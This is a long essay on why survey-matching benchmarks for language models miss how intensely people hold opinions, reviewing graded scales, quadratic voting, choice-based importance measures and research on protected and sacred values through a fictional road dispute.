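Graded options also can't distinguish between people who all choose "strongly". One opponent of the road might write to the local paper, while another might spend her savings on a lawyer. If 30% of a town strongly opposes the road, a model that puts 30% on that option matches the town regardless of which kind of opponent is more common. If the survey added "very strongly", people who chose it would still mean different things by it. How much this matters depends on how many people choose the strongest option and how differently they behave.

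The scale doesn't record whether people would refuse to trade. A landowner who would settle for enough money and a family who would refuse any sum both tick "strongly oppose". A council deciding whether to set up a compensation fund needs to know how many of each there are, because the fund will win over the landowners and probably insult the families. The council also can't assume that everyone with an absolute commitment ticks "strongly oppose". Someone who would refuse absolutely only if asked to sign away a family grave might tick "oppose" or even "favour".

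### When the omission is harmless

A distance between shares is still the right measure for somebody who only wants to know the shares, such as a newspaper predicting what percentage of people will tick "strongly oppose" in next month's poll.

A referendum also counts each person's answer equally, but how strongly people feel affects who votes. Suppose everyone with strong views votes, but only half of those with mild views do. If nobody in Ashby feels strongly, then out of every 100 residents, 30 vote for the road and 20 against, and the road goes ahead. If Morton's supporters have mild views and its opponents have strong ones, 30 vote for the road and 40 against, and it is rejected. The polls beforehand would have been identical, so a model with a perfect score on them would have been right about one result at most.

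The omission becomes more serious when developers use the score as a target. Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpinionQA is not a benchmark to be "indiscriminately optimized", for reasons unrelated to intensity. Matching a group's opinions may mean matching its racist views, a model that reproduced human opinion perfectly might also reproduce human biases, and models that adapt to each group could deepen polarisation. The warning also applies to intensity. A developer who used the four-option score to choose between Model Q and Model R would have no reason to prefer either, and training on shares alone never corrects a model for misjudging how much people care, except to the extent that the graded options record it.

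### The blind spots researchers already check for

Wu and Bodhwani have already described several ways a good score can conceal a bad error, and they recommend a check for each. Their review covers work up to October 2026.

Errors in subgroups can cancel out. Suppose two equally large groups answer a question with two options, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model reverses these figures, predicting 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Both totals are still 50 to 50, so the total variation distance for the population is zero, but within each group it is 0.6. Totals hide differences in intensity in the same way, because adding people together removes the differences between them. Subgroup errors are much easier to catch because Pew records each respondent's age, party and religion, so a researcher can recompute the score for each group. But OpinionQA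 has no general record of what respondents would give up for their answers, so a researcher can't group them by how strongly they hold their views.

A model can also give no probability to a rare answer. If people choose three options at rates of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model gives 70%, 30% and 0%, the total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance. This check would sometimes catch an error in intensity by chance, when the missing answer is "strongly oppose".

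Models can also make the opposite error. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compares models with human experts on security surveys, found that the models put too much probability on rare options. Agreement still looked high under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it looked lower under a score based on chi-square, which is more sensitive to errors on rare options.

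Differences between countries can shrink or grow without much effect on the usual scores. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how far each country's answers are from the average across countries, and compared that spread in simulated and real answers. They tested four open models with three ways of describing the simulated respondents. The most detailed gave each respondent a full profile of traits, beliefs and lifestyle. It had the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven of the eight combinations of model and survey, but it preserved only 14% to 59% of the real differences between countries. Naming only the country exaggerated the differences to between 184% and 501% of their real size.

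The flattening may partly come from the detailed profiles themselves, because the method drew their traits without regard to country. Still, another test by Chae and colleagues shows that a model could erase national differences entirely with little effect on the usual scores. They took the real survey answers and replaced every country's shares with the average. The resulting Jensen-Shannon divergence was only 9.3% of the typical model's error on questions about values, and 2.3% on questions about personality. Their own measure also relies on this divergence, so, as they acknowledge, two countries could swap places on an issue without changing the result.

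Wu and Bodhwani also ask researchers to report the population, the sampling, how they got the model's shares, and how uncertain the human figures are. They recommend giving results for the worst-served group as well as the average, and they warn that matching people's answers doesn't show that a model has captured their reasons. None of their recommended checks, including those in the appendices, concerns how strongly people hold their views. The closest is their advice to preserve who disagrees with whom, on which items, and "with what confidence". That could mean statistical confidence or respondents' certainty, but neither is the same as how strongly a view is held. Their list of 70 relevant works does include *MixDPO*, a training method that models preference strength.

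In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue against treating populations as "flat aggregates" of individuals. They want systems to model people's positions in a field such as medicine or law, and to weight views by considerations such as expertise, institutional role and fairness as well as by how many people hold them. In Morton, this would distinguish between the highways engineer, the councillor and the families, but not between two residents of equal standing, one of whom would drop her objection in exchange for a bus shelter while the other would refuse any offer.

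## Measuring how strongly people hold a view

To score a model on intensity, researchers first need to measure intensity in people. Suppose Dana and Lee both tick "strongly favour" when a survey asks about laws making it harder to buy a gun. A second survey gives each of them 100 credits to spread across ten policies, and casting n votes on one policy uses n² credits. Dana casts 8 votes for gun control, using 64 credits, and Lee casts 3, using 9. The choice of survey matters because Dana and Lee look identical on the first and very different on the second.

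### Graded options

Cavaillé and colleagues ask about each policy in two steps. Respondents first say whether they favour it, oppose it or neither. Those who take a side then say whether they favour or oppose it a great deal, moderately or a little. That gives seven possible answers, from −3 to 3. Questions with graded answers are quick to complete, and most polls already include some, so a benchmark could use them without collecting new data.

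Their typical failure is bunching: so many people choose the end of the scale that it no longer separates those who care a lot from those who don't. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2019), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Understanding Survey Response*, explain this with a model in which respondents want to be sincere but also want to send a signal, such as loyalty to a party. In the simplest version, which Cavaillé and colleagues set out in a 2022 draft of their experiment, the reported answer is

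(1 − z)x + zX,

where x is the sincere answer, X is the answer that sends the best signal, and z is the weight the person puts on signalling. All the answers run from −1 to 1. Suppose Dana's sincere answer is 0.9, Lee's is 0.3, their party's line is 1, and both have a z of 0.8. Dana reports 0.98 and Lee reports 0.86. If the survey offers only three levels of support, both round up to the top one.

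People may exaggerate how strongly they hold a view to influence policy, as well as out of party loyalty. Someone who mildly favours a reform and thinks the government reads polls has a reason to claim full support, because that makes the reform more likely. Researchers often combine several questions into an index to reduce noise in the answers, but this doesn't help much if people exaggerate in the same direction on all of them.

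### Importance items

An importance item is a follow-up question asking how important the issue is to the respondent personally. Cavaillé and colleagues use five answers, from "not at all important" (1) to "extremely important" (5), and multiply that number by the graded answer. If Dana and Lee both have a graded answer of 3, but she calls gun control extremely important and he calls it somewhat important, she gets 3 × 5 = 15 and he gets 3 × 3 = 9. The combined scale has 23 possible values instead of seven, but it requires one extra question per issue.

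Asking how important an issue is to people can separate those who give similar answers on the graded question, but Lee could also tick "extremely important" out of party loyalty. Many respondents are also reluctant to call any issue in a survey unimportant, since including it suggests that it matters.

A more basic problem is that people may not know how much weight they give an issue when they make decisions. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, point out that people asked for their most important issue often name one they have heard a lot about. In the British survey they used, which followed three terror attacks within four months, 31% named Europe, 13% named terrorism and another 13% left the question blank. Asking for a single issue also doesn't measure how much people care about the others.

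### Quadratic voting surveys

In a quadratic voting survey, the nth vote on an issue costs 2n − 1 credits, so Dana's eighth vote cost 15 credits and Lee's third cost 5. If people keep buying votes until the next one isn't worth its price, the price of their last vote indicates how much they value expressing that opinion. That price rises roughly in proportion to the number of votes, not the total spent, so the vote counts of 8 and 3 represent the strength of Dana's and Lee's views better than the 64 and 9 credits they spent.

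Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how each person voted on the other nine issues. Three votes on each of ten issues would cost 90 credits, so Lee's three votes are about what someone who cared equally about every issue would buy. He might also buy three votes here after spending 81 credits on abortion. Dana has 36 credits left, enough for exactly two votes on each of the other issues. Because respondents buy votes either for or against, the survey records both their position and how strongly they hold it.

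Cavaillé and colleagues show how the budget could undo some of the bunching. In their model, a budget too small for all the answers a person would otherwise give shrinks each one by a factor of

w / (w + λ),

where w is how much the person minds misreporting their answer on that issue and λ is larger when the budget is tighter. Suppose λ is 1 and Lee would put the maximum, 1, on both gun control and abortion. If w is 3 for abortion and 1 for gun control, his answers shrink to 0.75 and 0.5.

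Reluctance to compromise shows how strongly people hold a view only if they are more reluctant to compromise on the issues they really care about, as the model assumes. But a loyal partisan might be most reluctant to compromise on the party's priorities. Quadratic voting penalizes exaggeration, but some people may willingly accept the penalty.

The budget can also introduce errors. If it is too tight, people may choose more or less at random which issue to sacrifice. If they have credits left over, they may use them to express opinions they don't have. Somebody who casts 9 votes on one issue and 4 on another has 3 credits left, enough for a single vote on each of three issues they had meant to skip. And because all the issues share one budget, adding a wealth tax or reparations to the list could change the number of votes for gun control without anyone changing their mind about guns.

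### Choice-based measures

Hanretty and colleagues measured how much people care about issues without asking them directly. They wrote 34 policy questions, each with five concrete positions in a logical order, and surveyed 6,070 British adults in January 2018. Each person gave their own position on seven of the issues, then chose three times between two invented candidates, described only by randomly chosen positions on three of those seven issues. Respondents could also say they weren't sure.

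If people regularly reject candidates who disagree with them about the death penalty, but barely react to disagreement about trade, the death penalty matters more to them. Researchers can detect this only if they know each respondent's own position. Suppose half the public wants one policy, half wants the opposite, and everybody votes on that issue alone. Switching a candidate from one policy to the other gains as many votes as it loses, so the average effect is zero even though the issue decides every vote.

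From the choices, a statistical model estimates a distance between every pair of positions on an issue, which is how much support a candidate loses by holding one position when the voter holds the other. The importance of the issue is then

χ = Σ Σ πₖ πₘ |ψₖ − ψₘ|,

where πₖ is the share of people who hold position k, |ψₖ − ψₘ| is the distance between positions k and m, and the sums run over all the positions. In other words, χ is the average distance between two randomly chosen members of the public.

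The death penalty had the highest χ, at 0.85, although no major party was campaigning on it. Britain's relationship with the European Union was just behind at 0.84. Private involvement in the National Health Service ranked only 23rd, at 0.41. People strongly rejected candidates who wanted to privatise the service, but there was little disagreement on the issue, with almost 80% holding one of the two positions most opposed to private provision and fewer than 5% holding either of the two most in favour. So χ combines how much people care about disagreement with how much disagreement there is. That is sensible for finding issues that could split an electorate, but a low value doesn't mean that people don't care.

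When there are only two positions, held by shares p and 1 − p and separated by a distance d, the formula becomes 2p(1 − p)d. It gives 0.48d for the relief road in both Ashby and Morton. Since d should be much larger in Morton, this measure can distinguish the two towns, which the benchmark scores can't. But the basic model uses the same d for both sides, so it can't distinguish Morton, where the opponents care most, from Calder, where the supporters do. Hanretty and colleagues extended the model to let the weights vary with age, gender, education and attention to politics. A natural next step would be to let them also vary with a person's position.

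The method pools everyone's choices, so it needs a large sample and produces estimates for groups rather than for individuals like Dana or Lee. Researchers also have to write plausible positions for every issue. The candidates are imaginary, and people who know only three things about a candidate may react to issues they would ignore in a real election. Some people also find the choices hard. Respondents with no qualifications were 13 percentage points more likely than graduates to answer "not sure", though the gap was about the same in the share who couldn't or didn't name a most important issue.

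A simpler version does give results for individuals. In *Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions*, a preprint, respondents repeatedly pick the more important of two issues, and a statistical model uses the picks to estimate how much weight each person gives each issue. Each choice is easy, but respondents are again reporting what they think is important, and a separate question is needed to find out which side they are on.

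### Which answers predict what people do

Cavaillé and colleagues tested three of these instruments against behaviour. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 American adults about ten policies, including gun control, a wall on the Mexican border, abortion, the minimum wage and equal pay. They randomly assigned each person to graded options alone, graded options with importance items, or a quadratic voting survey with 100 credits.

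The respondents had all been entered in a lottery that would pay $100 each to 40 of about 4,000 people. They could then pledge some of their possible prize to one of four groups, which campaigned for or against gun control or for or against immigration, and keep the rest. The researchers later discovered that tax rules prevented them from passing on the donations, so they paid the winners in full. Respondents didn't know this when they made their pledges, so it shouldn't have affected the results.

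Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents completed two more tasks:

- In the punishment game, they decided how much of 100 dollars to give a political independent. They then learned that this person had supported a group in favour of immigration and another against gun control, and could change the amount. Few respondents held that combination of views, so most had to decide which issue mattered more to them.
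- In the letter task, they could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. The researchers counted the characters as a measure of effort, whichever side the writer took.

For each instrument, Cavaillé and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and estimated how much behaviour differed between people at the two ends. They call this difference the slope. The steeper the slope, the more sharply the instrument separates people who act from people who don't. The table shows how much steeper the slopes were than those for graded options alone, in standard deviations of the behaviour, with standard errors in brackets.

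| Behaviour | With importance items | With quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Donations on guns | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.59 (0.14) |
| Donations on immigration | 0.19 (0.10) | 0.37 (0.13) |
| Letters on the minimum wage | 0.08 (0.19) | 0.03 (0.24) |
| Letters on abortion | 0.38 (0.17) | 0.68 (0.21) |
| Punishment, in dollars | 0.39 (0.33) | 0.46 (0.34) |
| Punishment, as a share of the gift | 0.38 (0.33) | 0.98 (0.37) |

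Quadratic voting had the steepest slope for every behaviour except letters about the minimum wage, where the three instruments had nearly equal slopes. On guns, the gain of 0.59 corresponds to about 20 dollars in predicted donations. Graded options also did reasonably well, even on their own.

The evidence for importance items is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, both importance items and quadratic voting are better than graded options at identifying people who act. In the body, however, Cavaillé and colleagues call importance items statistically indistinguishable from graded options on all six measures. The discrepancy arises partly because the measures can be tested separately or together. A joint test on the two kinds of donation favours importance items (p = 0.005), while a joint test on the later tasks gives weaker evidence (p = 0.071). Importance items probably help, but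 less than quadratic voting and less reliably.

A steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean that the answers predict behaviour more accurately. The slope equals the correlation times the spread of the behaviour, divided by the spread of the answers. On the rescaled measure, Lee's "strongly favour" is at 1.00, but his 3 votes are at 0.71, because the scale runs from 7 votes against to 7 votes for. Most people buy few votes on most issues, so their answers are closer together. If the spread of the answers halves and nothing else changes, the slope doubles. Some of quadratic voting's advantage may therefore come from this narrower spread. Cavaillé and colleagues say that noise increased along with the signal, leaving the ratio between them fairly stable.

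The behaviours also required little of respondents. They had about a 1% chance of winning the prize, so pledging all of it cost them one dollar on average. Their letters averaged 76 characters on the minimum wage and 59 on abortion, or roughly a sentence. Results like these can help distinguish Lee from Dana, but we can't infer much from them about who would spend every weekend for a year campaigning against a road.

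Quadratic voting was also more demanding. Respondents had to watch a 90-second video explaining the system, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other instruments. Including other losses, such as duplicate responses, the researchers lost 10% of the quadratic voting data, compared with 4% for the other instruments. They found no sign that party or ideology predicted who left. But people who don't care much about any of the issues seem especially likely to quit a tedious political survey, and losing them would make the public look more passionate than it is.

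### What happens at the end of the scale

An earlier experiment gives a better idea of what the extra votes mean. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, randomly assigned registered American voters to give their views on ten policies using graded options, quadratic voting, or both in that order. Each group had a little over 1,000 people. Afterwards, respondents ticked any issues on which they wanted more information about taking action.

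About 42% of answers on the seven-point scale were at one end or the other, and 41% of answers in the quadratic survey were 3 or more votes for or against, so Quarfoot and colleagues treated both as "strong". People with strong positive answers asked for information at nearly the same rate in both surveys, 42.3% with the seven-point scale and 42.8% with quadratic voting. But the quadratic survey also separated these people by how many votes they bought. Those who bought exactly 3 were less likely than average to want information, and those who bought 4 or more were more likely. This comparison doesn't depend on how the answers are rescaled, so it is fairly good evidence that the extra levels contain real information, although ticking a box is an even weaker sign of commitment than pledging a lottery prize.

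The budget also led people to revise their votes more, about five times each on average compared with once for graded options, and to spend longer voting, 132 seconds rather than 102. Completion rates were similar, at 65% and 68%, so the higher dropout that Cavaillé and colleagues found may not be inevitable. People liked quadratic voting slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5, and some complained that the budget stopped them from saying what they really felt.

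Quarfoot and colleagues also found that opinion looked more moderate under quadratic voting, with fewer answers at the extremes and smaller differences between strong and weak supporters of the same party. They suggest, correctly, that how divided a country appears depends on how researchers ask. But these results are poor evidence that people are moderate, because ten votes on one issue use up all 100 credits, however strongly someone feels about the rest. There were also surprisingly few zeros, possibly because people were using up leftover credits, so a single vote may not reflect an opinion.

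### Making the survey easier to answer

Better software might reduce some of these errors. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a quadratic survey in which people first sort the options into positive, neutral and negative piles, then buy votes. They compared it with an ordinary list in a laboratory study of societal issues, using either 6 or 24 options. They analysed data from 40 participants, in groups of ten.

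The sorting step didn't clearly reduce mental effort. Participants reported slightly less effort with it for 6 options and slightly more for 24, but neither difference was statistically significant. Surprisingly, they rated the ordinary list as easier with 24 options than with 6, but that difference wasn't significant either. With ten people in each group, the study could only have detected a large effect.

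In interviews, all but one participant said that working out their preferences took mental effort, and a quarter found it taxing to keep track of the credits. Deciding the exact number of votes was a strain for 90% of those using the ordinary list and 60% of those using the sorting version. Of the 20 people who sorted first, 11 felt good about their final answers, compared with 6 of the 20 who used the ordinary list.

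If people work out how much they care while filling in the survey, the layout and the list of issues can affect their answers. A researcher comparing how strongly people in Ashby and Morton hold their views should at least give both towns the same issues, budget and interface.

### Comparing one person with another

Even with identical surveys, a fixed budget measures only each person's priorities and can't show that one person cares more overall than another. If Dana minded misreporting her views twice as much on every issue, every w in the formula w / (w + λ) would double. To keep her within the same budget, λ would also have to double, so her answers would stay the same. A passionate activist and a mildly interested voter with the same priorities therefore cast the same votes, as long as both use all their credits. Unspent credits might identify someone who cares about very little, but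 people seem to dislike leaving any.

This can reverse the comparison between the towns. Suppose an opponent of the road in Ashby has little interest in council business but slightly more in the road than in the rest, and spends 64 credits on 8 votes against it. An opponent in Morton is desperate to save the burial ground, the school, the hospital and the library, and buys 5 votes on each, for a total of 100 credits. The quadratic survey records 8 votes against the road in Ashby and 5 in Morton, although the person in Morton would do far more to stop it.

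The same caution applies to comparisons between groups. In their 2022 draft, Cavaillé and colleagues reported that 43% of people who favoured gun control bought at least 3 votes for it, while only 13% of opponents bought at least 3 against. This is close to the joint distribution needed to tell Morton from Calder, and it contradicts the common belief that opponents of gun control care more. But the votes show only that supporters gave gun control a higher priority among these ten policies. Opponents might have cared just as much about guns but even more about another of the policies.

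Graded options and importance items let people say that they care a lot about everything. But two people who tick "extremely important" may mean different things by it, so their answers can't establish which of them cares more. Comparing strength of opinion between people is a problem with all these instruments, though it takes a different form in each.

Cavaillé and colleagues suggest giving the credits a value outside the survey by letting respondents spend some of them on entries in a small cash lottery. Someone who cares little about any of the policies could then buy lottery entries instead of inflating a minor preference, and the researcher could see how much of the budget each person spent on politics. But a chance to win 50 dollars is worth more to some people than to others, so this would compare how much people care about the policies relative to money, not in absolute terms.

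## Finding the commitments people will not trade

The cash lottery that Cavaillé and colleagues proposed would reveal very little about the Morton families, because they refuse to compare the burial ground with money.

The landowner beside the route would accept some amount of money, say 80,000 dollars, and would hold out for more if the road mattered more, but the families would not accept any amount.

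It seems better to record an absolute commitment as its own category, next to the measure of intensity, than to score it as infinity. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea, though they point out that people who refuse all trades do seem to act as if the thing had it. Somebody who gave the burial ground infinite value would have to spend every spare hour and dollar protecting it, but Morton's families also go to work and buy shoes. If they gave the local hospital infinite value too, they couldn't use the numbers to decide which to save first.

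### What ordinary instruments record instead

The strongest option on a graded question is a poor guide to absolute commitments. Lim and Baron asked 230 students, mostly from Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, about 20 actions such as logging untouched forests. When students said an action should never be allowed, they rated the strength of their feelings about it an average of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they opposed an action but would accept it for a large enough benefit, the average was 3.6. Absolute commitments went with stronger feelings, but their average rating was well short of the top of the scale.

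A vote budget forces people to make trade-offs they reject. Suppose a Morton resident has two absolute commitments, to the burial ground and to keeping the maternity ward open. With 100 credits, she can cast 7 votes on each, which uses 98 credits. The survey then seems to show that she would trade some of one commitment for the other, even though she stopped at 7 votes only because she didn't have enough credits for more.

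Economists often ask people for the smallest payment they would accept for a loss, and many people refuse to name one. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, note that some researchers call these refusals "protest responses" and treat them as a fault in the survey's design. Suppose 100 residents answer the question about the road. Sixty name sums that average 2,000 dollars, and 40 refuse. If the analyst deletes the refusals as missing data, the council concludes that 200,000 dollars would satisfy all 100 residents.

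Replacing the refusals with a big number is no better. If each refusal counts as a million dollars, the average rises to 401,200 dollars, and at ten million it rises to about 4 million, so the result depends on the analyst's guess. If the refusals count as infinite, the average is infinite whatever the other 60 people said. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half refuse, but it would be the same if all 40 had instead named prices just above everyone else's. The council needs to know both that 40% refused and that the rest wanted 2,000 dollars on average.

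Survey designers sometimes avoid the problem by asking whether people would accept a particular sum. That gets more answers, but a "no" to 5,000 dollars could come from a family who would refuse any amount or from a landowner waiting for 6,000. Even people who name a sum may not be stating a price. Baron (1997) reviewed such surveys in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* and concluded that some answers express moral opinions about actions.

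### Asking whether any benefit would be enough

The most direct way to find absolute commitments is to ask about them. Lim and Baron gave students three options for each action:

- I do not oppose this.
- This should not be allowed unless the benefits are great enough.
- This should not be allowed under any circumstances.

Lim and Baron counted the last option as a protected value. Students chose it in 54.5% of their answers, but that doesn't show how common such values are, because the researchers had picked the actions from a pilot study to include many that people would reject outright.

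Lim and Baron asked further questions to test whether these answers had the properties that Baron and Spranca had predicted in *Protected Values*. If a value is a rule about actions, the amount of harm should matter less than whether someone breaks the rule. Only 36% of students with a protected value said an action was worse if twice as many people did it, compared with 50% of those who opposed the action but would allow it for a great enough benefit. The rule should also bind the person who holds it. Baron and Spranca had asked whether it was wrong to buy stock in an offending company even if another buyer would take the share at the same price. Lim and Baron asked more simply whether it was wrong to own such an investment, and 84% of those with a protected value agreed, compared with 51% of the other students who opposed the action.

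Some respondents could be bluffing, as a landowner might to get a better offer. Lim and Baron asked whether it was all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public. Students with a protected value were slightly more likely to agree overall (50% against 43%), but less likely to agree for 9 of the 20 actions. Bluffing therefore doesn't seem to explain most of these answers, although students paid a few dollars to fill in a questionnaire had little to gain by bluffing.

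Researchers can't tell from the topic alone which commitments will be absolute. Banning art that some people find offensive was a protected issue for 37% of the American students, 28% of the Malaysians and 9% of the Singaporeans. Researchers building a benchmark that covers several countries would have to ask the screening question in each of them.

### Why the question itself can offend

Some people object to comparing certain values with ordinary goods, as well as to trading them. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out such comparisons. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

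In a test of the difference between taboo and tragic trade-offs, 228 people read a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose between two sick boys. Participants also read that Robert had decided either quickly or after long thought. Their answers were used to score their outrage from 1 to 7.

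Outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert chose the money and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. It averaged 1.51 if he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 if he did so after long thought. People held it against Robert that he had needed to think about it. In the tragic version, they were less outraged by a slow decision (3.18) than by a quick one (4.37).

To answer a question about the price of a family grave, respondents have to do what Robert did. Some will refuse because no sum is high enough to tempt them, and others because they think a decent person wouldn't consider the question. Both groups are refusing to trade, and a researcher who mistakes either refusal for confusion or carelessness will lose the people the survey was meant to find.

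Such questions can also change the answers that come after them. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students to help stop a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. On a 7-point scale, liberals' willingness to help averaged 4.35 if they were asked first and 5.68 if they had already read a list of taboo trade-offs. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who mostly had no objection to the sales, or to Marxists, who disliked many ordinary market transactions too. Asking for a price early in a survey might therefore make some people look more committed than they otherwise would.

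### When a better offer increases opposition

Refused offers can't prove that people will never trade a commitment, because a larger offer might succeed. But if people just have a very high price, adding money to a deal should make them slightly less opposed, or at worst change nothing.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this by surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about. The researchers classed people as moral absolutists if they also rejected any trade on the issue, however great the benefit to their people. By this definition, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, 54% of the students about Jerusalem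 and the refugees' right of return, and around 80% of the refugees about the right of return.

Each person then responded to one of three kinds of hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the deals were:

- Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, and there would be two states.
- The terms would be the same, and the United States would also pay Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years.
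- The terms would be the same as in the first deal, and the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

In another experiment, students considered giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, with or without a payment of 1,000 dollars a year to each Palestinian family for ten years. Some of the added benefits weren't financial, such as a life free from the threat of war.

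The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who opposed compromise but were not absolutists, but it increased both among the absolutists. A high price can't explain that increase. The absolutists may have seen the payment as a bribe and felt insulted, but the other participants read the same offer and became less hostile. Feeling insulted by an offer of money for something is also a large part of holding it sacred.

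The symbolic concession worked better. It cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students roughly in half, even though it didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed. It also reduced support for violence among absolutist settlers, although the evidence on the average level of support was borderline. So absolutists reacted differently to different kinds of offer, which a single number for intensity would not show.

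The deals were imaginary, and the survey measured emotions and support for violence, not what people did. Absolutists may also differ from the others in other ways, such as how religious they are. But each person saw a deal chosen at random, so the comparison between absolutists who were offered money and absolutists who weren't is fair. The results suggest that a council's compensation fund could make Morton's families angrier, while an apology for an earlier wrong might help.

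### Moral conviction

Another set of questions measures whether people see an issue in moral terms. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that ask how far a person's feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, and how far they rest on fundamental questions of right and wrong. The answers usually run from 1, "not at all", to 5, "very much". The respondent decides what counts as moral, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that abortion is a moral issue and roads are not.

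Skitka and colleagues warn against using importance, certainty or similar measures as substitutes for moral conviction, because these sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite way. In an analysis of 21 issues, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with thinking it applied everywhere. They also link moral conviction to political engagement, intolerance of people who disagree, and resistance to settling a dispute by an agreed procedure. If Morton holds a referendum on the road, opponents with strong moral convictions may not accept that the result settles the dispute.

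*No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) found across three studies that people with moralised attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains. Ryan measured these attitudes rather than assigning them at random, so some other trait might explain part of these differences.

These questions are easy to ask and would be useful in a survey about the road, but they can't replace asking whether any benefit would be enough. Moral conviction comes in degrees, and someone who scores high on it may still be willing to bargain. A Morton doctor might oppose the road because she expects it to cause deaths, call this a matter of fundamental right and wrong, and still drop her objection as soon as the council agreed to a lower speed limit.

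### Absolutes that give way

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people who say "never" haven't thought hard about it. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions and called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make each of those actions acceptable. The students thought of one about half the time, but withdrew only around 10% of their absolute answers. In a later experiment, people had to look for counterexamples to half of the items. Their protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items and barely changed on the others (46% to 47%).

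Low probabilities had a much larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether a regulator should approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat had a possible benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and a possible harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. They counted a value as protected if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

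| Chance of harm | Protected value | No protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7.5% | 33.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 50.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28.2% | 72.4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 43.0% | 85.5% |

People who took a protected value literally would never have approved the wheat, since every row involves some chance of harm. Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held". They argue that repeating a policy often enough turns a small risk into a near certainty. If Morton's council does 1,000 jobs near the graves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging one, the chance of at least one damaged grave is 63%, so someone who accepts the risk for every job accepts that a grave will probably be damaged.

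This is a strong argument against treating every value people call absolute as infinite, but it doesn't show that people would trade all of them for a large enough benefit. People may round a chance of 1 in 10 million down to zero, as Baron and Leshner acknowledge. If the commitment is a rule against deliberately digging up graves, someone can also accept a tiny risk of an accident without breaking it. Even at the lowest risk, people with protected values approved the wheat less than half the time. Their answers to the screening question overstated how absolute their values were, but still distinguished them from people who answered the rest of the survey very differently.

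To deal with the rounding problem, Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied the amount of harm, from 1 to 125 occurrences. People accepted smaller harms more readily, and the amount mattered about as much for protected values as for others. In previous studies, people with protected values had said the amount didn't matter. The result may depend on how preferences are measured, since *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reports the usual insensitivity to quantity with one method but not with another.

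Other evidence suggests that these values are firmer than "weakly held" implies. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, which followed Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values*, presented people with environmental choices whose outcomes were described as either gains or losses. The wording had a robust effect on participants with few protected values and none on those with strong ones. Luttrell and Togans's *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (2020) likewise starts from the finding that attitudes people see as moral tend to survive a direct challenge.

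Much of the disagreement probably comes from who took part and what they were asked to give up. *Reframing Sacred Values* contrasts random samples of people involved in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict with the self-recruited American students in many earlier studies. A student who says "never" about dolphins may not have considered the matter before the study, while a settler who says it about land may have based major life decisions on that answer. Morton's families are more like the settlers, but most questions in a national opinion survey are more like the one about dolphins. Designers of a benchmark would need to find out whether a "never" reflects a long-held commitment or an answer to a question the respondent had not considered before.

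### A screening procedure

A researcher could find these commitments by adding four things to an ordinary survey. The first is a screening question based on Lim and Baron's three options, placed after the question about the respondent's position. It should include a fourth option, that the action is wrong as a general rule but exceptions are possible. When Baron and Leshner offered this option, people used it for 28% of answers, and very few of them also chose the absolute option. Without it, some of them would probably have chosen "under any circumstances" as the closest option.

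The question also needs a version for people who think that something must be done whatever the consequences. *Chapter 4 Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* argues that absolute duties to act are fairly rare, because they could create endless obligations. But *No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that protected values were more often linked to duties to act than to prohibitions. A survey that asked only what should never be allowed would miss these duties, however common they are. In Morton, a supporter of the road whose child died in a slow ambulance might hold an absolute commitment to building it.

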